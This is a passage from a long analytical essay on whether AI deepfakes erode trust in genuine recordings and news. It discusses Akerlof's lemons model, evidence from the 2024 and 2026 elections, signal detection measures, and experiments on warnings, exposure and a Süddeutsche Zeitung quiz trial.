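The right remedy depends on whether viewers are right about how common fakes are. If one innocent official in ten really is the subject of a fake video, a viewer who puts the chance of guilt at 36% is reasoning well, and the harm comes from the fakes. If the true figure is one in a thousand, but alarming news coverage has convinced viewers that it is one in ten, they will put the chance of guilt at 36% when the evidence justifies 98%. In both cases guilty officials benefit from the liar's dividend that Chesney and Citron described. Better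 ways to authenticate video would help in the first case, and accurate information about how rare fakes are would help in the second.

Some viewers may still believe every genuine video. Harris, in *Real Fakes*, argues that fakes can interfere with knowledge even then, because a true belief can lose the support that made it knowledge. A viewer who believes both the 50 genuine videos and the 90 fakes is right about the guilty officials, but has no good way to tell them from the innocent ones. This viewer's answers about the genuine videos would not change on a scale that measured belief in the officials' guilt.

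### Bad goods that drive out good ones

In the example of the officials, the number of genuine videos stays at 50 however many fakes there are. An economic model suggests that fakes could also reduce the number of genuine items. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) considers a used-car market in which sellers know the quality of the cars and buyers do not. Because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), all the cars must sell at the same price.

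In his model, put in dollars, cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If buyers could see the quality, every car with any value could be sold at a price that left both sides better off. Suppose instead that they can't, and that the going price is $1,000. Only people whose cars are worth less than $1,000 to them will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so no sensible buyer pays $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average car left is worth only $562.50 to a buyer. At any price *p*, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and ¾*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price, so no cars are sold.

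Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away, as well as the money buyers lose when sellers cheat them. In this extreme case, a researcher looking for cheated buyers would find none because nobody has bought a car, even though dishonesty has stopped the owners of good cars from selling them.

Akerlof applied the model to insurance, hiring and trade in poor countries, not to news, but the comparison is useful. A newspaper that spends a month authenticating a video pays for all of that work itself. If audiences trust its video no more than an anonymous clip, the newspaper has less reason to do the work next time. Reliable videos then become rarer, which gives audiences more reason for distrust, even if nobody involved has talked with a chatbot.

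The comparison is weaker where audiences can tell one source from another. A reader who cannot judge a video may still recognize the newspaper that published it and remember whether that newspaper has been right before. Akerlof notes that merchants who can identify good cars and guarantee their quality can profit. Similarly, distrust of anonymous clips might help a newspaper with a good record, if the distrust does not spread to newspapers.

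### How large the harm might be

An argument that a harm could happen does not show how large it would be. In Akerlof's model, the market disappears because buyers value the cars at only one and a half times what the owners do. If buyers valued the cars at two and a half times what the owners do, the average car on offer at $1,000 would be worth $1,250 to them, and trade would go ahead. The result for the officials is just as sensitive to the numbers. When the probability of a fake rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, the chance that a video shows real guilt falls only from 98% to 85%.

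The philosophers Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos, but argue that the threat "might still be negligible". They compare videos to signals between animals. Some harmless milk snakes have stripes like those of venomous coral snakes, but predators can still benefit from avoiding striped snakes as long as the mimics are not too common. They also find counterparts in photography to several things that keep animal signals reliable. People who share family pictures or advertise a room usually want to show what is really there, faking an image takes more effort than taking one, and a photojournalist risks punishment for doctoring a picture.

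Their point about effort is weaker now than it was in 2022, when they could write that a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing skill and a lot of footage. Bengio and colleagues report that many tools are now free or cheap and require no technical expertise. The threat of punishment still applies to professional journalists, but hardly to anonymous accounts. A shared interest in accuracy is also least likely where the liar's dividend matters most, because a politician caught on video and the voters watching it want different things.

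Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes both Fallis's and Rini's claims and argues that deepfakes are not particularly well suited to producing believable political misinformation. If so, fakes would deceive fewer people. But the argument does less to answer Rini, whose main fear is that people will stop believing genuine recordings, which could happen even if no fake ever deceived them.

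There is little data on how well these fears match reality. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a critical review of the evidence, finds "an abundance of literature speculating about the harms" of deepfakes to society. Bengio and colleagues report that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, and that AI companies found little sign that people widely shared the output of AI-powered influence campaigns. These findings make it less likely that viewers already face anything like the 90 fakes and 50 genuine videos in the example. But whether viewers accept a genuine video depends on how common they believe fakes to be, which these findings do not measure.

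## The case that the feared loss of trust is overstated

People who think the fear is overstated accept that AI can produce convincing fakes but doubt that the fakes change much, because people judge evidence largely by who supplies it. Some also suspect that alarming talk about AI causes some of the distrust that others blame on the technology.

### The elections of 2023 and 2024

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that the 2024 elections did not bring the flood of false AI content that many commentators had predicted. In India, researchers examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation in the British general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. In the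 United States, the News Literacy Project found that about 6% of the election misinformation it collected involved AI. Taking real pictures or quotations out of context was far more common.

Simon and Altay think politicians' willingness to lie and break other norms mattered much more than AI. The Indian media entrepreneur Ritu Kapur said "we didn't need AI for misinformation", because politicians supplied plenty of it.

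Existing distrust may help explain the apparent exception of Slovakia. Two days before its 2023 election, a fake audio clip suggested that the pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud, and the pro-Russian candidate went on to win. Simon and Altay point out that many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia, which could explain both the clip's spread and the pro-Russian candidate's victory. If they are right, distrust helped the fake to succeed, and a researcher who found unusual distrust among people who shared the clip could easily mistake it for an effect of the clip.

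They also argue that mass persuasion is hard with or without AI. An analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. Fakes compete with other campaign material for attention, and people who want false stories can already find as many as they like.

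These results seem to conflict with the ten-point shifts that Hackenburg's team measured after conversations with AI models. Part of the explanation is that researchers pay participants to have those conversations, while few people seek them out during a campaign. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites Pew Research Center data in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

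Most of this evidence is about votes and the number of fakes, neither of which measures trust. Someone could decide that every campaign video is probably fake and still vote for the party they have always supported. Election results alone would not show this loss of trust, because partisan loyalty makes votes hard to change.

Simon and Altay expect people may grow more sceptical of unfamiliar material online, while established news organisations "might not see much of an effect at all", since trust in them depends on partisanship, habit and other things AI does not directly affect. This is a reasonable prediction, but they acknowledge that researchers have not properly documented any rise in scepticism. They also limit their conclusions to broadly democratic countries, and say the evidence rules out strong effects on elections but not subtle ones.

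### The 2026 midterms

The small number of fakes in 2024 is no longer very reassuring. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm campaign. They were worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR that early assessments suggest the ads had little effect on votes. James Talarico won his Senate race in Texas despite being one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, although he might have won by more without them.

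The same elections did not settle whether public trust had suffered. Experts interviewed by the broadcaster CNA (2026) about AI ads and foreign interference in the midterms thought the real harm might have been eroded trust and deeper divisions. Bode and Groome describe survey data in which election officials named damage to public trust as one of their main worries about AI-generated content. These people know elections well, but their opinions do not measure voters' trust. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, had already warned that the lack of a catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability".

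### Forged photographs and the people who police them

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote makes a more general argument against the idea that deepfakes will destroy trust in recordings. The paper replies mainly to Rini, who argues that watching a video has been like seeing the event, so viewers have not needed to trust the person who filmed it. Once convincing fakes are possible, she argues, viewers do need to trust that person, so video becomes more like one person's word and no longer works as a backstop.

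Habgood-Coote replies that viewers have always relied on other people. He compares recordings to instruments such as thermometers. Someone who reads a thermometer doesn't take anyone's word for the temperature, but does depend on other people to design, make and maintain thermometers properly. Viewers similarly depend on photographers, editors and broadcasters to follow rules against deception and to punish those who break them. Some people have always broken those rules, for instance by cutting footage misleadingly or presenting it out of context. Deepfakes add to the rule-breaking, which Habgood-Coote calls a "quantitative downgrade", meaning that recordings become less reliable but remain the same kind of evidence.

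His history of photography supports this view. William Mumler was tried in 1869 after passing off multiple exposures as pictures of spirits, and the *New York World* then asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, Eugène Appert photographed actors posing as members of the Paris Commune, replaced their heads with those of real communards, and sold the results as pictures of the Commune's atrocities. In 1898, film-makers used toy boats to stage naval battles of the Spanish-American War.

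In the 1880s, American newspaper journalists also commonly invented details to brighten their stories, and "fake" was a neutral word for the technique. By the late 1890s, reporters had begun to present themselves as a profession committed to facts, and "fake" had become an insult. News photographers later adopted the same standard. They could still fake photographs, but doing so now risked their reputations, and manipulated photographs became less common after the 1930s.

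This is good evidence that trust can recover without a technical solution. It also shows how slow the recovery can be, since more than 60 years passed between the Mumler trial and the end of the 1930s. Some fakes misled people for most of that time. For example, in the 1930s a historian took Appert's composites for real photographs of staged scenes.

The recovery also depended on newspapers that could refuse to employ a faker, a threat that means little to someone posting anonymously. Habgood-Coote suggests turning "deepfake" into a term of condemnation, as "fake" once became, and taking down open-source tools for making deepfakes. Removing the tools looks much harder now that so many are free or cheap. When he wrote, he could describe most deepfakes as "superbly janky" and stress how much skill a good one required. That part of his argument is out of date, but his argument about social rules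 does not depend on it.

A dispute from the 2024 US presidential campaign shows how such checks can still work. People spread claims that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake, pointing out that the crowd did not appear in the reflection on the side of her plane. The Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the plane was angled away from the crowd. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own photographs. These checks were possible because the event was public, whereas a bribe secretly recorded in a hotel room may have no other witnesses.

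News organisations can also fail to catch fabrications. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an effort by Iranian operatives to place almost 100 fabricated stories, credited to seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the writing was convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice also tested popular chatbots and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created it. Chatbots are therefore a poor check for people who ask them whether a picture is real, as some did with the Netanyahu briefing.

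### Well-placed trust

If readers who learned of the Iranian stories came to trust the outlets that published them a little less, a survey would record a decline in trust in the press, even though those readers had become better informed.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued against treating more trust as a goal in itself. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she notes that people who placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff would have done better to trust him less. She says the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture on auditing, she adds that trust is valuable to the people who give it only if they place it well, and that misplaced trust can be very valuable to swindlers.

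Applied to AI, her argument means that researchers cannot treat every fall in trust as harm. They need to know whether authentic sources have lost more trust than they deserved to lose. Suppose that people estimate how likely two kinds of online video are to be genuine, before and after deepfakes become common:

| Kind of video | Share that is genuine | Average estimate | Fall in trust | Justified fall | Unjustified fall |
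|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous clips | 90%, then 70% | 90%, then 70% | 20 points | 20 points | 0 points |
| Clips checked by a newspaper | 99%, then 99% | 95%, then 85% | 10 points | 0 points | 10 points |

Trust in the anonymous clips falls twice as far as trust in the newspaper's clips, but only because the anonymous clips have become less reliable. The newspaper's clips are as reliable as ever, so the smaller fall is the mistaken one. A survey that asked about online video in general might find a decline of about 15 points and could not separate the justified loss of trust from the mistaken one.

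Whether a loss of trust is harmful also depends on how accurate people's trust was to begin with. If only 70% of the anonymous clips had ever been genuine, an estimate of 90% would have been too high, and the fall to 70% would be an improvement. Trust in news may instead be too low already. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good on average at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. This supports their argument that people are hard to fool, but if people already doubt true news too much, a further general loss of trust would make their judgement worse.

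Some evidence suggests that people direct their distrust at particular sources. Simon and Altay cite research finding that alarming news coverage of misinformation, which usually presents it as a social media problem, lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in print news. *Populist attitudes and politicians' disinformation accusations* (2022) reports an experiment with 1,330 people in which trust in a news outlet fell after a politician accused it of spreading disinformation. Trust in the media in general fell only among participants with strong populist attitudes. An average across all participants could make this wider loss of trust look negligible, even if it was considerable within that group.

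It is hard to say how much trust a source deserves in everyday life, because nobody knows what share of the videos people see are genuine. Experimenters can choose the videos and so know which are genuine, but their mixture may be quite unlike what people see at home.

Justified doubt can also do harm, as in the example of the bribed officials, where viewers had good reason to doubt genuine videos. A test for unjustified distrust would miss this harm because the viewers made no mistake. To detect it, researchers would have to find out how many convincing fakes are in circulation and how easily people can verify a genuine recording.

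### Warnings as a cause of distrust

Chesney and Citron worry that educating the public about deepfakes would help liars. The wider problem is that a warning may itself lower trust.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, tested whether alarming talk about disinformation does harm itself. In May 2022 they randomly divided 1,790 Americans into three groups. One group read a news-style article that stressed the dangers of online disinformation. Another read a balanced article that described the same research, along with studies showing that disinformation reaches few people. The third read nothing. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

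People who read neither article already rated made-up news as a serious problem, with an average rating of 5.6. The alarming article raised the rating by 0.17 points, while the balanced one lowered it by 0.81. The alarming article also reduced satisfaction with American democracy by 0.19 points and raised support for restricting online speech by the same amount. The balanced article had neither effect. Neither article significantly changed people's willingness to accept election results or their support for democracy as a system of government.

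The alarming article's effects on satisfaction and on support for restrictions are small and uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in satisfaction runs from 0.01 to 0.37 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect such effects to build up as people read more warnings, but they tested only a single article, and its effects may have faded within days. They did not ask whether participants trusted the news, recordings or one another, though they cite earlier studies in which warnings made people doubt both true and false information.

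If warnings do lower trust, it is harder to work out how much distrust AI causes. Suppose trust in video falls by 10 points in a year when deepfakes become common and newspapers write about them constantly. The fall alone does not show how many people lost trust because a fake deceived them and how many because they read the articles, or whether the articles were accurate. If the articles were accurate, their readers' doubts are a justified, indirect effect of the technology. If the articles exaggerated, better reporting could restore some of the lost trust without any change to an AI model.

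Reassuring people may also lead them to trust too easily if the danger is real. The balanced article made people less worried, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not test whether readers judged the danger more accurately. Simon and Altay concede that the alarm before 2024 may have done some good. If warnings made companies, officials and voters more careful, the quiet elections that followed do not show that the warnings were unnecessary.

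People who had read neither article were already highly concerned. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that years of public warnings had influenced everyone in the study, including this comparison group. If so, their experiment measured the effect of one more warning and could not detect any effect of the earlier ones, which would have been the same in all three groups.

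## Does exposure to fakes lower trust in authentic material?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not test whether reading their alarming article about disinformation made participants doubt a true story. To find out, researchers have to show people both authentic and fake material and record how often they accept each. They also need to determine whether someone who rejects more fakes has become better at spotting them or just more suspicious of everything.

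### Discernment and response bias

Psychologists separate these two changes with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every item seems genuine to a viewer to some degree. Authentic items tend to seem more genuine than fakes, but the two kinds overlap, so the viewer has to choose a threshold and accept whatever exceeds it. Discernment is how much more genuine authentic items seem than fakes, on average. Response bias depends on where the viewer sets the threshold.

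Researchers estimate both from two proportions. *H* is the share of true items that a person accepts as true, and *F* is the share of false items that the same person accepts as true:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.842 for 80% and −0.842 for 20%. A d′ of 0 means that a person cannot tell true from false, and higher values mean better discernment. A negative c means that the person leans towards belief, a positive c means that they lean towards disbelief, and a c of 0 means that they lean neither way.

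Suppose that a warning about deepfakes lowers people's acceptance of true items from 80% to 70%, and of false items from 30% to 20%:

| | True items accepted | False items accepted | Discernment (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80% | 30% | 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37 | −½ × (0.842 − 0.524) = −0.16 |
| After the warning | 70% | 20% | 0.524 + 0.842 = 1.37 | −½ × (0.524 − 0.842) = +0.16 |

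People are no better than before at telling true items from false ones, but they are now more inclined to disbelieve both. A researcher who tested only false items would find that people reject 80% of them, up from 70%, and might conclude that the warning worked.

Whether the shift does harm depends on what proportion of the items people see are fake. If half are fake, people in this example are right 75% of the time both before and after the warning. But *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) cites research estimating that the vast majority of the news people see is accurate. If 95% of items are true, the share of correct judgements falls from 79.5% to 70.5%, because the additional true items people wrongly reject far outnumber the additional fakes they catch.

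Many studies use a simpler measure, subtracting belief in false items from belief in true ones. In the example, this gap is 50 points both times, so it gives the same answer as d′. But the two measures can disagree. If acceptance of true items fell from 95% to 85%, and of false items from 60% to 45%, the gap would grow from 35 to 40 points while d′ fell from 1.39 to 1.16. The choice of measure therefore matters when judging past research. Tulin and colleagues cite a 2023 reanalysis in which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied signal detection methods to earlier experiments with games that teach players to recognise fake news, and concluded that the games had not improved players' ability to tell true news from false.

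Overall accuracy can't replace the two measures either. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) asked 87 people to judge 18 real videos and 18 made with current AI tools, including Google's Veo 3. They were right 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. People who accepted 80% of the real videos and 60% of the AI ones as real would score 60%, and so would people who accepted 40% and 20%. Both groups would have the same discernment (a d′ of 0.59), but the first would believe most of the fakes and the second would reject most of the authentic footage.

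### Warnings about fakes

Most experiments in this field test warnings, since warning people is easier and more ethical than deceiving them. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two such experiments, both run online in 2020. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. A randomly chosen half of each group also saw a notice above the video, which said that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes and that software could now make people appear to say things they never said.

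Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video, so it made people more suspicious of the real video without helping them pick out the fake. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the result does not show that the warning made people worse at telling the two apart.

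The second experiment used only a genuine video of a real politician. It showed Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising in a 2002 debate to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants knew his party, so the statement would have seemed out of character. Among those who did not receive the notice, 24.2% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 34.6% of those who did. The notice also lowered the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points, even though participants had just watched him do so. A test of persuasion would not detect this kind of harm, because nobody had argued anything about Romney's views or shown participants anything false.

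However, the notice was directly above the video, and some participants may have taken it as a hint about that clip. A news report about deepfakes watched days earlier would give no such hint. Ternovski and colleagues measured the effects within the same survey and said that future research should test how fast they decay. They also noted that people may see many warnings in ordinary life, which could make the effect larger.

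*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) looks beyond deepfakes to other attempts to protect the public. In three online experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation corrected some false beliefs but also made people more sceptical, including of accurate information. A later *Author Correction* (2024) added funding from Facebook's owner, Meta, to the paper's declaration of competing interests.

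Tulin and colleagues studied generative AI directly and used signal detection. In November 2023 they randomly divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another watched a similar video about using the same tools for art. The third watched nothing. Everyone then saw four genuine news items and four false ones made with AI, each with a headline and a picture, and said whether each event had ever happened.

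People who had watched the disinformation video called more items fake than people who had watched nothing. The odds ratio was 1.16, which would raise the share of "fake" answers from, say, 52% to about 56%. The video had a similar effect on genuine and false items, so it did not improve discernment. Average discernment across all participants was very poor (d′ = 0.15).

The evidence for a change in response bias is weaker than readers might expect from the paper's subtitle, which refers to a decrease in the "believability of news". With the signs reversed to match the formula above, average c was 0.07 in the group that saw no video and 0.22 in the group that saw the disinformation video. That is a move towards disbelief, but the differences in c between the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The significant result (p = 0.019) came from an ordinary logistic regression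 on more than 7,000 separate answers. Each person gave eight answers, and someone suspicious of one item is likely to be suspicious of the next, so the answers contain less independent information than their number implies.

Eight items are too few to measure one person's bias well. With four genuine items, a participant can accept only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of them, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so the researchers had to replace those proportions with 1% and 99%. An experiment with 40 items per person would be much more likely to show whether the threshold moved.

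The art video gave an odds ratio of 1.11, which was not significantly different from no effect or from the effect of the disinformation video, so it is unclear whether people reacted to the warning about politics or just to learning what the tools can do. Many of those who saw the disinformation video wrote that it scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe, although their answers changed by only a few percentage points.

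All these experiments prompt people to think about authenticity, which they seldom do unprompted. Tulin and colleagues cite research in which people spontaneously questioned whether information was true less than 10% of the time. Asking "is this real?" can itself make people suspicious. This makes the overall level of suspicion in an experiment a poor guide to suspicion in everyday life, though it does not explain the difference between the groups, since both are asked the question. Ternovski and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by first asking whether the politician believed what he was saying and leaving questions about deepfakes until the end. The warning increased doubt on that indirect question too.

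### Seeing fakes and being fooled by them

Researchers often use "exposure" to describe being warned about fakes in general, seeing a fake, and discovering that one has been fooled, although these could have quite different effects. Seeing a fake may not affect trust at all if the viewer never notices it. Discovering that one has been fooled could do the most damage, because it gives people personal evidence that their own judgement fails.

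Vaccari and Chadwick ran an early test in 2020 using a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. The full video then reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is impersonating Obama. Some of the 2,005 British participants saw the whole video, and others saw clips that ended before the reveal. Cutting the reveal did not make people more likely to believe that Obama had used the insult, but it did make more of them unsure, about 36% compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. Ternovski and colleagues interpret this as evidence that deepfakes increase uncertainty.

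People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to be unsure, so something else about those people might explain their lower trust. Even if the link is causal, the estimated loss of trust was only 0.015 points on a four-point scale. Every group saw a deepfake, so the experiment compared one that viewers could recognize as fake with one that they could not. The researchers measured nothing after the survey ended.

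*Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether exposure to fakes lowers trust in authentic material. One group watched realistic AI-generated videos, clearly labelled as such, while a comparison group watched videos made by people. Both groups, 100 participants in all, then watched videos made by people. Those who had started with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later ones were authentic and less confidence in their own judgements. They also felt less socially connected.

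Participants came to doubt real videos without being fooled by fake ones, because labels told them which of the first videos were artificial. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of seeing AI videos from the effect of being warned about them, because a label on a lifelike video also demonstrates what AI can do. It also cannot show whether discernment changed, because the second set contained no fakes and *F* could not be calculated. Participants who had become more doubtful of real videos might also have become better at catching artificial ones. The researchers measured doubt during the second set of videos, so the experiment shows an immediate effect, and with 100 participants the size of that effect is uncertain.

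Labels might have the opposite effect when only some items carry them, because people who expect AI content to be labelled may take a missing label as a sign that an item is genuine. Ternovski and colleagues cite an experiment by Pennycook and others in which warnings on some fake headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, designed an experiment with 877 Germans to test for the same effect in images. If people extended their new confidence to unlabelled fakes, they would lose discernment. Whether labels produce general doubt or misplaced confidence may depend on what people see next. Wolf's participants then saw only authentic videos, while social media users see labelled and unlabelled items mixed together.

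The amount of false material matters as well as its presence. Altay and colleagues (2024) varied how much of the news participants saw was false, which tests the effect of a less reliable news supply without requiring a warning to participants. Such an experiment needs a second set of items, from a different source and with a known mix of true and false items, to distinguish justified from unjustified doubt.

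To isolate the effect of learning that one was fooled, researchers would have to show convincing fakes to two groups, later tell only one of them the truth, and compare the fall in trust between them. The DISARM experiment described earlier came close to this design, but everyone in it eventually learned of the manipulation. A fake can also affect people it does not fool. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on research in which deceptive videos lowered support for a politician even among viewers who suspected them. A study that excluded viewers who were not fooled would miss this effect.

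### Readers of a German newspaper

The experiments described so far measured what people said, usually within minutes. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) also recorded what people did over the following months. The researchers worked with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich daily that employs one of them.

In February and March 2025, 17,199 people took one of two randomly assigned quizzes. In the AI quiz, participants saw three pairs of pictures and had to identify which in each pair were AI-generated, with "both" and "none" among the four possible answers. They got 28% right, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. In the comparison quiz, participants saw only real pictures and had to name the countries they came from, and they got 88% right. Afterwards everyone answered questions about misinformation and their trust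 in six news outlets and social media platforms.

The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in all six outlets, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. The abstract of the 2025 version by Campante and colleagues reports a fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations, while the July 2026 version reports about 0.05 for the individual outlets. The two figures are consistent because the larger one comes from an index that combines the six ratings. That index fell by 0.037 points on a scale that runs up to 3, and its standard deviation was 0.397, so the fall was 0.09 standard deviations. Combined ratings vary less from person to person than single ones do, so the same fall in points is larger when measured in standard deviations.

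Trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell only slightly, by 0.019 points from an average of 2.91 out of 3. That is equivalent to about one reader in 50 lowering their rating by one point. A study with a few hundred participants would almost certainly have missed a drop this small.

The researchers could link the answers of about 6,000 participants to their use of the newspaper's website. In the three days after the quiz, participants who had taken the AI version visited 2.5% more often than those who had taken the other version. From an average of 4.7 visits a day, that is roughly one extra visit every nine days. The increase then shrank and was no longer statistically significant from the sixth day onwards.

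The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 97% of those who had taken the AI quiz were still subscribed, compared with 96% of those who had not, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. Few people cancel within five months, so this amounts to roughly a third fewer cancellations. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2.1 points. But the trial registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), listed browsing and subscriptions among the main outcomes before the experiment, so the researchers did not choose them after seeing the results.

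### Why trust fell while visits rose

Campante's explanation is that trustworthy news becomes more valuable when it is scarce. In beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, he says he wondered whether people who realised how hard it is to tell real from fake would be more willing to pay for news they trust.

In the paper's simple model of this idea, readers want accurate information, and each outlet's reports contain some error. AI fakes add ∆ to the error of an ordinary outlet. A trustworthy outlet can check its material, so its error grows by only α∆, where α is between 0 and 1. Trust in both outlets falls because both become less reliable, but the trustworthy outlet's lead in accuracy grows by ∆ − α∆ = (1 − α)∆.

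Suppose a reader expects 5 in 100 stories in a good newspaper to be wrong, and 20 in 100 on social media. After a quiz like this one, the reader revises those figures to 7 and 40. A survey would record less trust in the newspaper. But the expected gap between the two sources has grown from 15 wrong stories per 100 to 33, which is a good reason to visit the newspaper more often. The survey measures trust in one outlet, while the decision to visit depends on how that outlet compares with the alternatives.

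Some of the results fit this account. Visits to political and economic news rose among readers who normally took little interest in politics, while visits to sports pages did not change. Readers who found the AI quiz hard increased their visits and kept their subscriptions more than those who did not, but the researchers did not assign difficulty at random, so these readers may differ in other ways. In the comparison group, finding the quiz hard made no difference to visits or trust, so frustration with a hard quiz is probably not the cause.

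The trust ratings support the model less clearly. The model predicts that less trustworthy outlets lose more trust. In points, Instagram and the tabloid *Bild* lost more than twice as much as *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but TikTok lost only about as much as *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Readers already rated TikTok close to zero, so it had little trust to lose. In standard deviations, all the losses were similar. The quiz also had no significant effect on how much readers said they would pay for news, although one would expect that amount to rise if they had come to value a reliable source more.

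Another possible explanation is that readers appreciated learning something useful from the newspaper's quiz. The comparison quiz also came from the newspaper, but it was much easier and may have taught readers less. Timing could also explain part of the gap between participants' stated trust and their behaviour. Participants rated their trust straight after failing to recognise the AI pictures, while the researchers counted visits over days and cancellations over months, so trust might have recovered by the time readers decided whether to renew.

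A second survey in February 2026 found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust. This is consistent with the original effects fading within a year, but the survey used a different and much smaller sample. It was precise enough to rule out an effect on concern as large as the original 0.31 standard deviations, but for most outlets it could not rule out a fall in trust as small as the original 0.05. Participants rated *Süddeutsche Zeitung* 2.997 out of 3 on average, which left almost no variation to study.

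### Why subscribers may not represent a country

Of the people who took the quizzes, 94% already subscribed to *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, and about half were 60 or older. The newspaper had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024, well under 1% of Germany's population. These subscribers had a newspaper they trusted to turn to when the quiz shook their confidence in online pictures. Someone who trusts no news outlet might respond to the same quiz by avoiding news altogether.

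Even among these participants, only those who were already heavy readers made extra visits, about 0.26 more a day. If people outside the sample behave more like the light readers, who did not change their habits, nationwide concern about deepfakes could lower trust everywhere and send very few people to better sources.

High initial trust also limited what the survey could detect. Almost everyone had given *Süddeutsche Zeitung* the top rating, so a reader whose confidence dropped from complete to strong might still have chosen 3 out of 3. In a country where average trust in a newspaper is nearer the middle of the scale, the same quiz could produce a larger measured fall or a different reaction.

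The same team has since run a larger trial with about 150,000 subscribers, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante et al., 2025). According to the registration, one group received an email with an article and quiz on how to spot deepfake videos, another received a different story, and a third received no email. The trial can test whether teaching people to recognise fakes brings them back to the newspaper more than an ordinary article does. But its main outcomes are browsing and subscriptions, so it may not show how trust changes. The participants again all pay for *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

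## Does falsely calling evidence fake work?

If people have become quicker to doubt authentic recordings, someone caught on one may benefit from calling it fake. Two research teams have tested this by showing people evidence of a real political scandal, followed by a false denial from the politician. Both found that a false denial can help the politician, but their results for video differed. Neither team could measure how much of the benefit depends on the existence of deepfakes.

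### Five experiments in the United States

Schiff and colleagues surveyed 15,287 American adults in five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of real offensive remarks, on subjects such as race or gender, by one of four former politicians (two from each main party). Most participants read a transcript, but 3,467 people in the first and fourth experiments watched the video instead.

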